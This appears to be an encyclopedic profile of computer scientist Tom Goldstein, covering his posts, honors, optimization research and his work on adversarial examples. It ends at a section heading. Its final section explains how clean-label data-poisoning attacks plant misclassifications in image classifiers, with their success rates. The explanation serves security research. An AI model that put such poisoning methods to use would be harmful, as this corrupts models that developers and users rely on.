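# The career and research of Tom Goldstein, computer scientist at the University of Maryland

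## Education, posts, honors and leadership at Maryland

Tom Goldstein is the Volpi-Cupal Endowed Professor of Computer Science at the University of Maryland, where he directs the Center for Machine Learning. He also has an appointment in the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS) and helps lead TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which Maryland runs with three other universities. He trained as a mathematician and first became known for a fast algorithm for reconstructing images. His later work concerns the security of machine learning systems and ways to tell machine-written text from human writing. The Supreme Court lawyer Tom Goldstein is a different person.

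The TRAILS profile *Tom Goldstein* places his research where machine learning meets optimization, the mathematics of finding the inputs that make some quantity, called the objective function, as small as possible. In image reconstruction, the objective function may measure how badly a candidate picture fits a scanner's readings. Its gradient gives the direction and rate of its fastest increase, so small steps in the opposite direction reduce it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, with up to billions of adjustable numbers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training a network is also an optimization problem. The objective function measures the network's errors on a set of examples,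 and the gradient shows how to adjust each number to reduce them. A specialist in image reconstruction could therefore move into machine learning and keep using most of the same methods.

### Education and postdoctoral years

Goldstein earned a BA in mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis in 2006. He then studied applied mathematics at UCLA under Stanley Osher, earning an MS in 2007 and a PhD in 2010 with the dissertation "Algorithms and Applications for L1 Minimization." A year before he finished, he and Osher published the paper that introduced the split Bregman method, a fast way to solve a family of optimization problems common in imaging. Thomson Reuters named it a "new hot paper" in computer science in July 2011, according to the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics' prize program, *2012 Prizes and Awards Luncheon* (2012).

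The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded part of Goldstein's subsequent work through a $135,000 postdoctoral award that ran from August 2010 to July 2014, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. In his final report to the NSF, Goldstein described two lines of work. The first sped up first-order methods, which use only the gradient, for fitting large models and for computing across many machines. He reported proving the strongest convergence guarantees then available for accelerated methods on constrained problems. The second also used second derivatives to fit sparse models much faster than conventional methods. He released code for both so that people with no training in numerical analysis could use the results.

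Goldstein appears to have worked at Stanford until at least the summer of 2012 and then at Rice until he joined Maryland in 2014, though Maryland's biographies usually name Rice first. In July 2012, SIAM listed him as a postdoctoral scholar in the Information Systems Laboratory of Stanford's electrical engineering department. According to the UMIACS profile *Thomas Goldstein*, he completed a fellowship in electrical and computer engineering at Rice "before coming to UMD" and had also held a post at Stanford. UMIACS also lists an undated job as a data scientist at the Washington University School of Medicine.

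In 2017, Goldstein named Osher, Richard Baraniuk, Guillermo Sapiro and Mario Figueiredo as influences on his research. He called Christoph Studer and Gavin Taylor, two long-time collaborators, "an endless source of good ideas." The remarks appear in the University of Maryland's *Assistant Professor Jon Froehlich and Assistant Professor Tom Goldstein named Sloan Fellows for 2017*.

### Rank and endowed professorship

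Goldstein was still an assistant professor in April 2019. By the end of that year he was an associate professor with an endowed post, which is permanently supported by a donor's gift and gives its holder steady research money. He and Hal Daumé III, a Maryland professor who works on language processing, became the first Pier Giorgio Perotto Endowed Professors. A committee of faculty from inside and outside the department chose both unanimously, according to the University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III and Tom Goldstein Selected as Pier Giorgio Perotto Endowed Professors*. The announcement is undated, but it mentions work under review for a 2020 conference, which suggests late 2019. The Volpi Family Foundation funded the professorship, and the Maryland E-Nnovation Initiative Fund, a state program for university research, matched the gift. The professorship was intended to develop and keep junior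 and mid-career faculty.

The Volpi-Cupal Family Endowed Professorship is almost certainly the Perotto professorship renamed for its donors, not a second honor. The University of Maryland's *Endowed Chairs & Professors* lists the same two men as holders of the Volpi-Cupal professorships, which were funded by a Volpi-Cupal gift and the same state program. The university was using the new title by the end of April 2024, when it reported on a prize for one of Goldstein's inventions, so the change came in the four and a half years before that. The department's profile, the University of Maryland's *Tom Goldstein*, has "Volpi-Cupal Endowed Professor" in the heading but still has "Perotto Associate Professor" in the biography.

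That biography also gives an outdated rank. Maryland promoted Goldstein to full professor effective July 1, 2023, according to the University of Maryland's *Promotions Announced for UMD Computer Science Faculty Members*. He was the only one of the six people in that round to reach that rank. In November 2026 the college's list of endowed chairs still had him as an associate professor, but that entry was out of date, since the college had called him professor when it gave him an award in May 2026.

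### The Center for Machine Learning

Maryland opened the Center for Machine Learning, which was meant to bring together existing work across the campus, with a workshop in March 2019. Its first director, the computer vision researcher David Jacobs, recruited a core group of five faculty members, including Goldstein. According to Maryland Today's *Center for Machine Learning Launches*, the initial funding came from UMIACS and the College of Computer, Mathematical, and Natural Sciences. The bank Capital One also provided support, which included endowing three faculty positions.

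Jacobs took a year's leave in 2022 to work at Meta, and Goldstein became interim director for one year on July 1. He planned to hire several new faculty members, expand and modernize the center's computers, and create a postdoctoral position to coordinate its activities and supervise joint projects. Four months before ChatGPT's release, he told UMIACS that the next round of hardware would include high-memory machines for work on large language models (*Goldstein Named Interim Director of UMD Center for Machine Learning*, 2022).

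Goldstein stayed on after his interim year as director ended in the summer of 2023. The university called him director, without "interim", when it announced a 2024 supercomputing award to his team, and again in April 2024. By March 2025 the University of Maryland Center for Machine Learning listed 21 faculty members, including Goldstein and Jacobs, up from the dozen UMIACS had reported in 2022. It is unclear how much of that growth came from hiring, since the list includes established professors of mathematics, physics and engineering who may only have become affiliated with the center.

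Goldstein also runs a lab. The University of Maryland's *Current Students*, a roster from about 2024, lists 14 students and 19 former members and reflects how his interests changed. Those who left between 2017 and 2019 had mostly worked on optimization, computer vision and distributed computing, while several of the 14 students worked on language models. Many alumni went to companies, including Google, Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Others stayed in research institutions. Jonas Geiping, a former postdoc who co-authored much of the lab's later work, took a faculty post at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany.

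### TRAILS

TRAILS began on May 4, 2023, with $20 million in funding, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society* (2023). Its other members are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Daumé directs it. Goldstein is a co-principal investigator, one of the researchers who share formal responsibility for the grant, and he leads the program's work on methods and metrics. This work involves new algorithms and new ways of measuring AI systems, and it aims to make these systems reflect the interests of everyone with a stake in them.

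The institute was still active in 2026 and still funded by its original award. Ventsias (2026), writing for the university in August, put its support at $20 million from the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the same total as at the launch. In March, TRAILS announced 11 grants of up to $25,000 each for work with communities outside the universities, as George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026) reported. In August, it gave just over $515,000 in its fourth round of seed funding to five research teams, none of which includes Goldstein. David Broniatowski, the deputy director, said these projects should grow beyond TRAILS with outside support.

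### Grants and supercomputers

Goldstein's largest project as leader is a $3.1 million effort to protect machine learning systems from deception, for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. Herd (2020) announced it that April in *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*. He has also worked on teams led by others, including a $7.5 million collaboration among several universities on why deep learning works, which he joined as an associate professor (University of Maryland, *Goldstein Part of $7.5M MURI Award to Study Theoretical Aspects of Deep Learning*).

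The first of Goldstein's two projects with the US Department of Energy is an award of computing time for 2024 from a program called INCITE. The principal investigator is Abhinav Bhatele, a Maryland specialist in high-performance computing, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Democratizing AI by Training Deployable Open-source Language Models* lists Goldstein as co-principal investigator. TRAILS's *News* incorrectly credits Goldstein with winning this award and leading the second project.

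The department measures such awards in node-hours, where a node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. Bhatele's team received 600,000 node-hours on Frontier in Tennessee, plus 100,000 on Polaris and 50,000 on Aurora, both in Illinois. The team's proposal was one of 75 winners, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Wins DOE Award to Advance AI Using Supercomputers*. The team aimed to spread the training of large models efficiently over many processors, using AxoNN, software from Bhatele's group; to try alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models; and to adapt the trained models to practical tasks. Goldstein said he was interested in models that small academic labs could use, with "smaller memory footprints and adaptive compute capabilities at deployment." Adaptive compute means that a model can do more calculation on some inputs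 than on others. For a university group, the machine time may matter more than a cash grant would, because the largest models are too big for the computers that most academic labs own.

The second project has $7 million for AI tools that help people write parallel programs, in which hundreds or thousands of processors work on one problem at once. Harshitha Menon of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads it. Bhatele and Goldstein's share is about $1 million over three years, according to TRAILS's *UMIACS Team Aims to Boost High-Performance Computing Software Development Using AI*. Bhatele explained that language models write ordinary sequential code well, but their parallel code is often confusing or broken. Goldstein's task is to help models handle very long scientific programs. He planned either to feed a model the whole program, potentially millions of words of code, or to build a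 retrieval system that passes on only the relevant parts. Suitable training data is scarce because most collections of code are sequential and licenses restrict the use of many, so the team expected to gather some examples by hand and generate others with language models. At the start of the project, the goal was to make developers at least ten times as productive.

### Honors

SIAM gave Goldstein the $1,000 Richard C. DiPrima Prize in July 2012. The prize goes to a junior scientist who finished a doctorate one to three years earlier. SIAM cited his dissertation and the split Bregman method, which it called "remarkably effective" for problems in compressed sensing and image processing.

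Goldstein won a Sloan Research Fellowship in February 2017, worth $60,000 over two years. He was one of 126 recipients of the award, which goes to promising early-career scientists in the United States and Canada. UMIACS described him at the time as an expert in high-performance systems and distributed computing. His colleague Jon Froehlich also won a fellowship, the first time the department had received two in one year.

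DARPA gave him its Young Faculty Award before the end of 2019, since the Perotto announcement already lists it. The department's profile also lists a JP Morgan Faculty Award, without a year. He received two Amazon Research Awards, though the profile mentions only one. According to Amazon Science's *Tom Goldstein*, the fall 2021 award was for efficient graph algorithms, which work on data in the form of networks, and the 2023 award was for "Building Safer Diffusion Models." Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.

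On April 29, 2024, Goldstein and his younger colleagues Abhimanyu Hans and Avi Schwarzschild won the information sciences category of Maryland's Invention of the Year competition for Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text. Four of the 154 inventions disclosed at the university over the preceding year won, one in each category, according to the University of Maryland's *Goldstein Leads Team to Invention of the Year Honors*.

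Goldstein's most recent honor is the Distinguished Faculty Award of his college's Board of Visitors, for a research program that has drawn national and international attention. The college presented it on May 1, 2026 (University of Maryland, *College Celebrates 2026 Employee Award Recipients*, 2026). William Regli, the computer science professor who nominated him, called Goldstein a "once-in-a-generation" researcher in responsible AI. Brachfeld, in *Three CS Faculty Members to Receive CMNS Awards*, cited his research's contribution to Maryland's rise in the national rankings for artificial intelligence.

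## Optimization research, from image reconstruction to neural networks

Goldstein's dissertation, which Osher supervised, dealt with L1 regularization: adding a sum of absolute values to an objective function, which favors solutions with many zeros. A standard use is to recover a clean image u from noisy data f. In 1992 Osher and two colleagues had proposed choosing the u that minimizes

total variation of u + (μ/2) × ‖u − f‖²

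Total variation is the sum of the sizes of the jumps between neighboring pixels. ‖u − f‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the image u and the data f, and μ sets the weight of this term. Noise creates many small jumps, so the total variation term penalizes it. A sharp edge adds no more to total variation than a gradual slope of the same height, so the method preserves edges. Because total variation is a sum of absolute values, many of the differences between neighboring pixels in the best image are exactly zero, which gives flat regions with clean borders.

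The absolute values also make the problem hard. The graph of |x| has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1 and no gradient exists. Ordinary gradient methods rely on the slope shrinking toward zero near the minimum. Here it does not shrink, and in the best image many of the differences are exactly zero. Rounding off the corner restores the gradient but leaves such a tight bend that the method must take tiny steps.

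In the slides *The Split Bregman Method for L1-Regularized Problems*, Goldstein (2008) attributed the difficulty to "coupling" between unknowns. An absolute value plus a square is easy to minimize when each unknown can be solved for separately. Total variation links every pixel to its neighbors, so the problem can't be split into small, independent ones.

### The split Bregman method

Goldstein and Osher, in *The Split Bregman Method for L1 Regularized Problems*, got around the coupling by giving the differences a variable of their own. Write Du for the list of differences between neighboring pixels. A second list, d, should end up equal to Du, and a third, b, accumulates the mismatch between them. The method works on

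|d| + (μ/2)‖u − f‖² + (λ/2)‖d − Du − b‖²

where |d| is the sum of the absolute values in d, and λ sets how tightly the last term ties d to Du. Each pass has three steps:

1. Solve for u, with d and b fixed. The absolute values no longer involve u, so this is a smooth problem. For denoising, an approximate answer is enough: one sweep through the image that resets each pixel to a weighted average of its noisy value and its neighbors, adjusted for d and b.
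2. Solve for d, with u and b fixed. Each entry now stands alone and has an exact answer called shrinkage: take Du + b and move each value toward zero by 1/λ, stopping at zero.
3. Add the remaining mismatch, Du − d, to b.

The passes repeat until the image stops changing. The name comes from Bregman iteration, which L. Bregman published in 1967 and Osher had already brought into image processing. Step 3 is a simplified form of Bregman iteration.

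A two-pixel image is small enough to work through by hand. Let f = (0, 4) and μ = λ = 1, with d and b starting at zero.

| Pass | u | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.33, 2.67) | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | (1.56, 2.44) | 0.89 | 1 |
| 3 | (1.37, 2.63) | 1.26 | 1 |
| 4 | (1.25, 2.75) | 1.51 | 1 |
| Limit | (1, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The first pixel is past its limit of 1 after the first pass, and the second pass moves it further away. Each later pass removes a third of the remaining error. The answer is (1, 3) because raising the first pixel shrinks the jump at a constant rate, while the squared error grows faster the further the pixel moves. The two effects balance at 1, and the second pixel mirrors the first.

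The need for b is clearer when the best image is flat. With f = (0, 1), the answer is (0.5, 0.5). An ordinary penalty method has no b and relies on λ alone to force d and Du together. Its solution still has a jump of 1/3 at λ = 1 and 1/101 at λ = 50. Shrinking the jump further requires raising λ, which makes the step that solves for u harder. The objective function in that step curves 3 times as steeply in one direction as in another at λ = 1, and 101 times as steeply at λ = 50. Problems with such a large ratio are called ill-conditioned, and fast iterative solvers stall on them. Split Bregman can leave λ at 1 because b builds up until the mismatch between d and Du is gone, so the jump shrinks from 1/3 to 1/9 to 1/27 and on toward zero. For real images, Goldstein and Osher found that λ = 2μ usually worked well.

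### The 2008 tests

On a 3 GHz desktop computer, Goldstein and Osher's split Bregman method removed noise from a 512 by 512 photograph in 0.24 seconds. Two versions of a solver based on graph cuts, a method that treats the pixels as a network and looks for the lowest-weight way to divide it, took 0.71 and 1.51 seconds. The problems differed slightly, because the graph-cut solver minimized anisotropic total variation, in which the penalty for an edge depends on its direction, while split Bregman minimized the isotropic version, which is less likely to leave artifacts. Split Bregman's time was for an approximate answer, since the program stopped once a pass changed the image by less than 0.5%. Getting within half a gray level of the exact solution took almost 50 passes, although the picture after 10 looked nearly the same.

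The other tests were on compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than usual by assuming that the image is sparse in some suitable representation. An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image, so needing fewer measurements could shorten the scan. The tests compared the method with linearized Bregman, an earlier algorithm. Both methods spend most of their time on two Fourier transforms per pass, so the number of passes is a fair measure of computing time.

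On a noiseless synthetic image with half the data, split Bregman needed 10 passes and linearized Bregman needed 367. Much of that gap came from the strict accuracy target, because linearized Bregman slowed down badly near the solution. With noise added and a looser target, split Bregman needed 5 passes and linearized Bregman needed 35. The gain was small on real scanner data from a phantom, a test object filled with salt water. Reconstructing its image from 30% of the data took 40 passes with split Bregman and 51 with linearized Bregman. Goldstein and Osher also chose the measurements at random, which they acknowledged is impractical for most MRI.

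They considered versatility the bigger advantage. Linearized Bregman cannot handle total variation, whereas split Bregman could combine it with a second L1 term and reconstruct the phantom in 35 passes.

### An older method in a new setting

Most of the technique behind split Bregman was more than thirty years old. The review *Proximal Splitting Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2019) traces the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to French work of the 1970s and describes split Bregman as a rediscovery of it. Goldstein had said much the same on his web page *Split Bregman* (2014), where he called the method a "re-interpretation" of ADMM "specially adapted to L1 problems."

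Split Bregman allows several rounds of solving for u and d before each update of b. People normally use a single round, which makes the method identical to ADMM, and Goldstein and Osher had found that this was usually most efficient. *Distributed Pose Graph Optimization using the Splitting Method* (2025) explains the equivalence while applying the idea to a problem in robotics. The variable d was not new either. Goldstein and Osher's paper follows an earlier splitting for deblurring, and Goldstein's slides credit Wang and Zhang with introducing it independently.

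The combination and the evidence for it were still new. The earlier deblurring method had raised λ, while Goldstein and Osher kept it fixed and showed that approximate steps requiring little computation were then enough. They also showed how to handle isotropic total variation and several L1 terms at once, and Goldstein released code. It seems fair to credit them with turning a general method into a practical tool for imaging, and SIAM cited roughly this contribution when it gave Goldstein the DiPrima Prize.

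Goldstein and Osher had proved that if the method converges, its limit is a solution. Once d equals Du, the last term has the same value for the method's answer as for any true solution, so the method's answer must be at least as good on the other terms. They had not proved that the alternating steps always converge, and the link to ADMM helped to fill this gap. Esser (2009), in *Applications of Lagrangian-Based Alternating Direction Methods and Connections to Split Bregman*, used the existing theory of ADMM to justify both alternating and inexact steps. Setzer (2009), in *Splitting Methods in Image Processing*, proved convergence by showing that the algorithm is also equivalent to Douglas–Rachford splitting, another established method.

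Those proofs did not cover total variation, the main application. Nien and Fessler (2014), in *A convergence proof of the split Bregman method for regularized least-squares problems*, noted that both proofs assume the differences Du determine the image u, but adding the same amount to every pixel changes u without changing Du. Cai and colleagues had avoided this assumption but required an exact solution at every step. Nien and Fessler's proof allows inexact steps when the data term is a sum of squares, as in denoising, provided that the errors have a finite sum and that the data and the differences together determine the image.

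Goldstein, Brendan O'Donoghue, Setzer and Richard Baraniuk then sped up ADMM in *Fast Alternating Direction Optimization Methods* (2014). They used momentum, an idea Yurii Nesterov introduced for gradient descent, in which the algorithm continues some way further in the direction of the last change after each pass. This improves the guaranteed error after k passes from a multiple of 1/k to a multiple of 1/k². The guarantee requires both parts of the objective function to be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and one part to be quadratic. Total variation does not qualify because it is built from absolute values, whose graphs have straight sides. For such problems, the team added a restart rule. If a pass fails to reduce a measure of the remaining error, the algorithm discards it and starts building momentum again. The restarted method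 always converges, but without a guaranteed rate.

In the denoising tests, acceleration reduced ADMM's passes from 178 to 112 on one difficult setting and from 21 to 10 on an easier one. It helped a simpler relative, the alternating minimization algorithm, far more. On the difficult setting, that algorithm's passes fell from 2,839 to 162 and its running time from 20.6 seconds to 1.2, slightly less than accelerated ADMM's.

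### PhaseMax

Total variation denoising is a convex problem, so a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall. Phase retrieval, in its original form, is not convex. In X-ray crystallography, for example, a detector records the strength of each wave but not its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. The task is to find n unknown numbers x from m measurements bᵢ = |⟨aᵢ, x⟩|, where each aᵢ is known and ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the unknowns. In a convex problem, every point between two solutions is also a solution. Here, both x and −x fit the data, but the point halfway between them, zero, does not.

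An earlier remedy, PhaseLift, replaces x with a table of all the products of its entries. This removes the ambiguity, because the table is the same for x and −x, but increases the number of unknowns from n to about n². *PhaseMax* (Goldstein and Studer, 2016) keeps the original n unknowns. It relaxes each equation to an inequality, |⟨aᵢ, x⟩| ≤ bᵢ, which makes the set of allowed points convex and leaves the true signal on its boundary. It then takes a rough guess x̂ and finds the allowed point furthest in that direction. If x is a single number and the measurement is |x| = 3, for example, the allowed points run from −3 to 3. Any positive guess leads to 3 and any negative guess to −3, and both fit the data equally well. PhaseMax also has a companion problem, called its dual, that existing solvers can handle. The dual is a standard L1 problem, which links the method to Goldstein's earlier work.

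With many unknowns, the quality of the guess matters a great deal. Goldstein and Studer measured it by α, which is 1 for a guess in exactly the right direction and 0 for one at a right angle to the truth. For random, noiseless measurements of a complex-valued signal, they proved that PhaseMax succeeds with probability at least

1 − exp(−(αm − 4n)² / 2m), whenever m > 4n/α.

For 100 unknowns and a guess that is 45 degrees off, α is 0.5 and the guarantee applies above 800 measurements. With 1,000 measurements, the guaranteed probability of success is more than 99%. When n is large, a random guess is nearly at a right angle to the truth, and the number of measurements needed grows like n^1.5 instead of n. Better guesses can be computed from the data. For real-valued signals, about 2n measurements can produce a good guess and 3.5n more can recover the signal, while the theoretical minimum is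 2n − 2 in total.

In Goldstein and Studer's simulations, non-convex methods needed fewer measurements than PhaseMax. On real images taken through a light-scattering material, an algorithm from 1972 had the smallest error. PhaseMax's advantages are its explicit guarantee and its convexity, which makes it easy to add terms such as total variation. Sohail Bahmani and Justin Romberg had studied the same formulation shortly before. Their guarantee covers every possible guess at once but requires many more measurements.

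### The loss landscapes of neural networks

The objective function of a neural network, usually called its loss, is not convex either, and no comparable trick makes it so. Gradient methods still train some networks easily but fail on others. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), Li, Xu, Taylor, Studer and Goldstein plotted the loss as a surface to try to find out why. A network has too many weights, its adjustable numbers, to plot them all, so the team started from the trained weights, chose two random directions, and computed the loss at points across the plane they span.

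Such plots can mislead because of scale. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Yet a step of fixed length barely disturbs large weights and can wreck small ones, so the same network may appear to lie in a broad valley or a narrow ravine. The team's solution, filter normalization, works on one filter at a time, a filter being the group of weights that computes one feature. It rescales the filter's part of the random direction d to the size of the filter itself, θ:

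d ← (d / ‖d‖) × ‖θ‖

A step then changes each filter in proportion to its size.

The team tested this on the old question of whether networks in flat valleys do better on new images than networks in sharp ones. They trained a nine-layer image classifier in small batches of 128 images and in large batches of 8,192. In ordinary plots, the small-batch solution looked flatter without weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, but the large-batch solution looked flatter with it. Small batches gave the lower test error both times, so apparent sharpness did not predict test error. After filter normalization, the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper, in line with their higher error.

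The best-known plots concern skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Li and colleagues compared networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers with and without them. At 20 layers the connections made little difference. Without them, the 56-layer surface was chaotic, with large regions where the downhill direction did not point toward the solution, and the 110-layer surface was worse. The central valley kept almost the same width and shape from 20 layers to 110 when the networks had skip connections. Making the layers wider also smoothed the surface.

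This may explain why very deep networks without skip connections are hard to train. A typical network starts with a loss below 2.5. On the smooth surfaces, the valley extended up to a loss of 4 or more, so training would probably begin inside it. On the chaotic surfaces, the valley was shallower, and a network could start outside it, where the gradient gives little guidance. The team's failure to train a 156-layer network without skip connections is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

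A two-dimensional slice through so many dimensions can hide much of the loss function's shape. Any dip or ridge in the plot also exists in the full loss, but a smooth bowl shows only that upward curvature dominates on average. Li and colleagues therefore computed the strongest upward and downward curvature of the full loss at each plotted point. In the smooth regions the downward curvature was negligible, and for one network design it stayed below 1% of the upward curvature over a large area. The evidence comes from image classifiers trained on a single collection of small photographs.

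Random directions failed completely at showing the path that a network takes during training. The team explained this using a result from PhaseMax that two random directions in high dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A random plane therefore misses nearly all of the movement. When the team chose the plane to fit the path, two dimensions captured between 40% and 90% of its variation.

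Other researchers adopted the plots. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) reports a similar smoothing in a small network after adding skip connections that run straight to the output. *Cliff Diving* (2022) adapts filter normalization to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and plots the reward instead of the loss.

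## Security research on adversarial examples and data poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often too small to see. An attacker can find it with the same gradient calculations that train the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a photograph, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss until the network gives the wrong label.

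Researchers first demonstrated such examples in 2013, and other researchers quickly broke most of the defenses that followed. One of the few to survive was adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, it is one optimization problem inside another:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y, θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

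Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change, which cannot move any pixel value by more than ε. The inner problem is to find the most damage an attacker can do to the current network, and the outer problem is to choose the weights that minimize that damage.

### Free adversarial training

The inner problem makes adversarial training slow. The usual attack takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each one it trims δ to keep it within the limit. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With seven attack steps and one more round to update the weights, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training.

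Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed nearly all of this extra cost. Goldstein was the senior member of the team. Their method relies on the fact that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels. It works as follows:

1. Add the current δ to a batch of images, run the batch forward and back once, and keep both gradients.
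2. Move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and trim it to the limit.
4. Repeat with the same batch until it has had m turns. Then take the next batch, starting from the δ left over from the last one.

The team also divided the number of epochs, or full cycles through the training data, by m, so the total number of passes stays the same. For example, if each batch is used eight times, 200 epochs become 25.

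The shortcut has two drawbacks. Each pass computes the next step for δ using weights that the same pass then changes, so the attack is slightly out of date. The network also trains on the same batch many times in a row and may forget what it learned from others. When the team replayed batches without any attack, a small m barely affected accuracy, but a large m reduced it drastically.

The table gives the main comparisons. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each value by up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet.

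| Data and training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.0% | 0.0% | 13 hours |
| CIFAR-10, seven attack steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 90 hours |
| CIFAR-10, free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 13 hours |
| ImageNet, two attack steps | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours |
| ImageNet, free, m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 hours |

On CIFAR-10, the free method matched seven-step training in a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, it was somewhat less robust than two-step training. A larger network closed most of that gap but took 2.4 times as long to train, which cancelled much of the time saved. When the attacker was limited to changes of at most 2, the free method kept 43% accuracy on ImageNet, while a standard network fell to about 0.05%.

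Each ImageNet run with the basic network took about two days on one workstation with four P100 graphics processors. Two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 processors. Those teams trained against attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

"Free" adversarial training was no slower than the team's own standard training, but that standard training was slow. *Fast is better than free* (2020) pointed out that the method still needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while standard training could take minutes.

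### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Even the best of these networks misclassified more than half of the attacked images. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), Goldstein and his co-authors used a theorem from geometry to answer whether any classifier could do much better.

An image with n pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. If one class's region fills at most half of the cube, the other regions together fill at least half, and nearly every point in a cube is close to any set that large. The share of the cube further than ε from those other regions is at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A change of length ε can give any image in the class outside that share a different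 label.

The last step limits how many of the class's images can sit in the safe part. If the density of the class is never more than U, then a random image from it is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the diagonal of its cube is about 55 units long. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the formula gives 99.97% for a change of length 1.

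Real photographs are far less spread out because neighboring pixels resemble each other. They are concentrated in small parts of the cube, where the density is very high. If a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee unless ε exceeded about 18. A change that size is a third of the cube's diagonal and would be plainly visible.

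The bound on density is therefore the most important assumption, but the theorem has other limits. It requires a label for every point in the cube, so it does not cover a classifier that can answer "I don't know", although an attacker could still alter images to get that answer. An adversarial example may also exist but be too hard to compute. The guarantee also depends on how one measures the change. At the CIFAR-10 tests' limit of 8 out of 255 per pixel, the formula guarantees nothing even when U is 1. A tighter version helps only if the class fills a very small part of the cube, which is realistic for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

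The team also tested whether larger images are easier to attack simply because they have more pixels, as is commonly believed. They enlarged MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier. The length of the image, by the same measure, also doubles, so the attack is no easier. However, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attributed much of this difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which lowers U. This fits the theorem, but a comparison of two datasets is weak evidence for a general rule.

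"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" calls the question in its title "ill-posed." Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to an image are measured. The paper's theorem rules out perfect robustness for some kinds of data. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, however, and the theorem does not show how close existing defenses are to the limit for real images.

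### Poisoned training data

To use an adversarial example, an attacker must control the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In a clean-label attack, the tampered examples have correct labels, so a person checking the data sees a picture of a frog labeled "frog" and has no reason to remove it. The attacker needs no access to the labeling process and could put pictures online and wait for someone to collect them.

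In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) aimed to make a network misclassify one chosen image, the target, without changing its other predictions. They altered training images so that each still looked to people like an ordinary member of its class, but its internal representation in the network closely resembled the target's. A network trained on these images with their correct label would then tend to give the target the same label.

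The attack worked best on transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer. On a task of telling dogs from fish, attacks using a single poisoned picture succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points on average. The setting favored the attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could memorize every example, including the poison. The team acknowledged that a 100% success rate is not possible in general.

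When the team retrained the whole network, an attack with a single poisoned training example failed because the earlier layers learned to tell it apart from the target. Attacks with about 50 poisoned examples succeeded roughly 60% of the time on a small network, and 70% of the time when the team chose targets unusual for their class.

Both experiments assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Their attacker trains stand-in networks on a collection of images similar to the victim's. A poison that is close to the target in one network's internal representation may be far from it in another's, so the team designed several poisons to surround the target. If a network's last layer puts all of these poisons in one class, it must also put everything between them,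 including the target, in that class. The attack therefore has more room for error when the victim's network differs from the stand-ins.

When five of the 500 training images were poisoned and only the network's last layer was retrained, the attack's success rate was near or above 50% for most of the networks tested. When the whole network was retrained, the basic attack almost never worked. A stronger version succeeded more than 60% of the time against designs that the attacker had used as stand-ins for the target network, but it still did poorly against a design that differed more from them.

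### How realistic were the tests?

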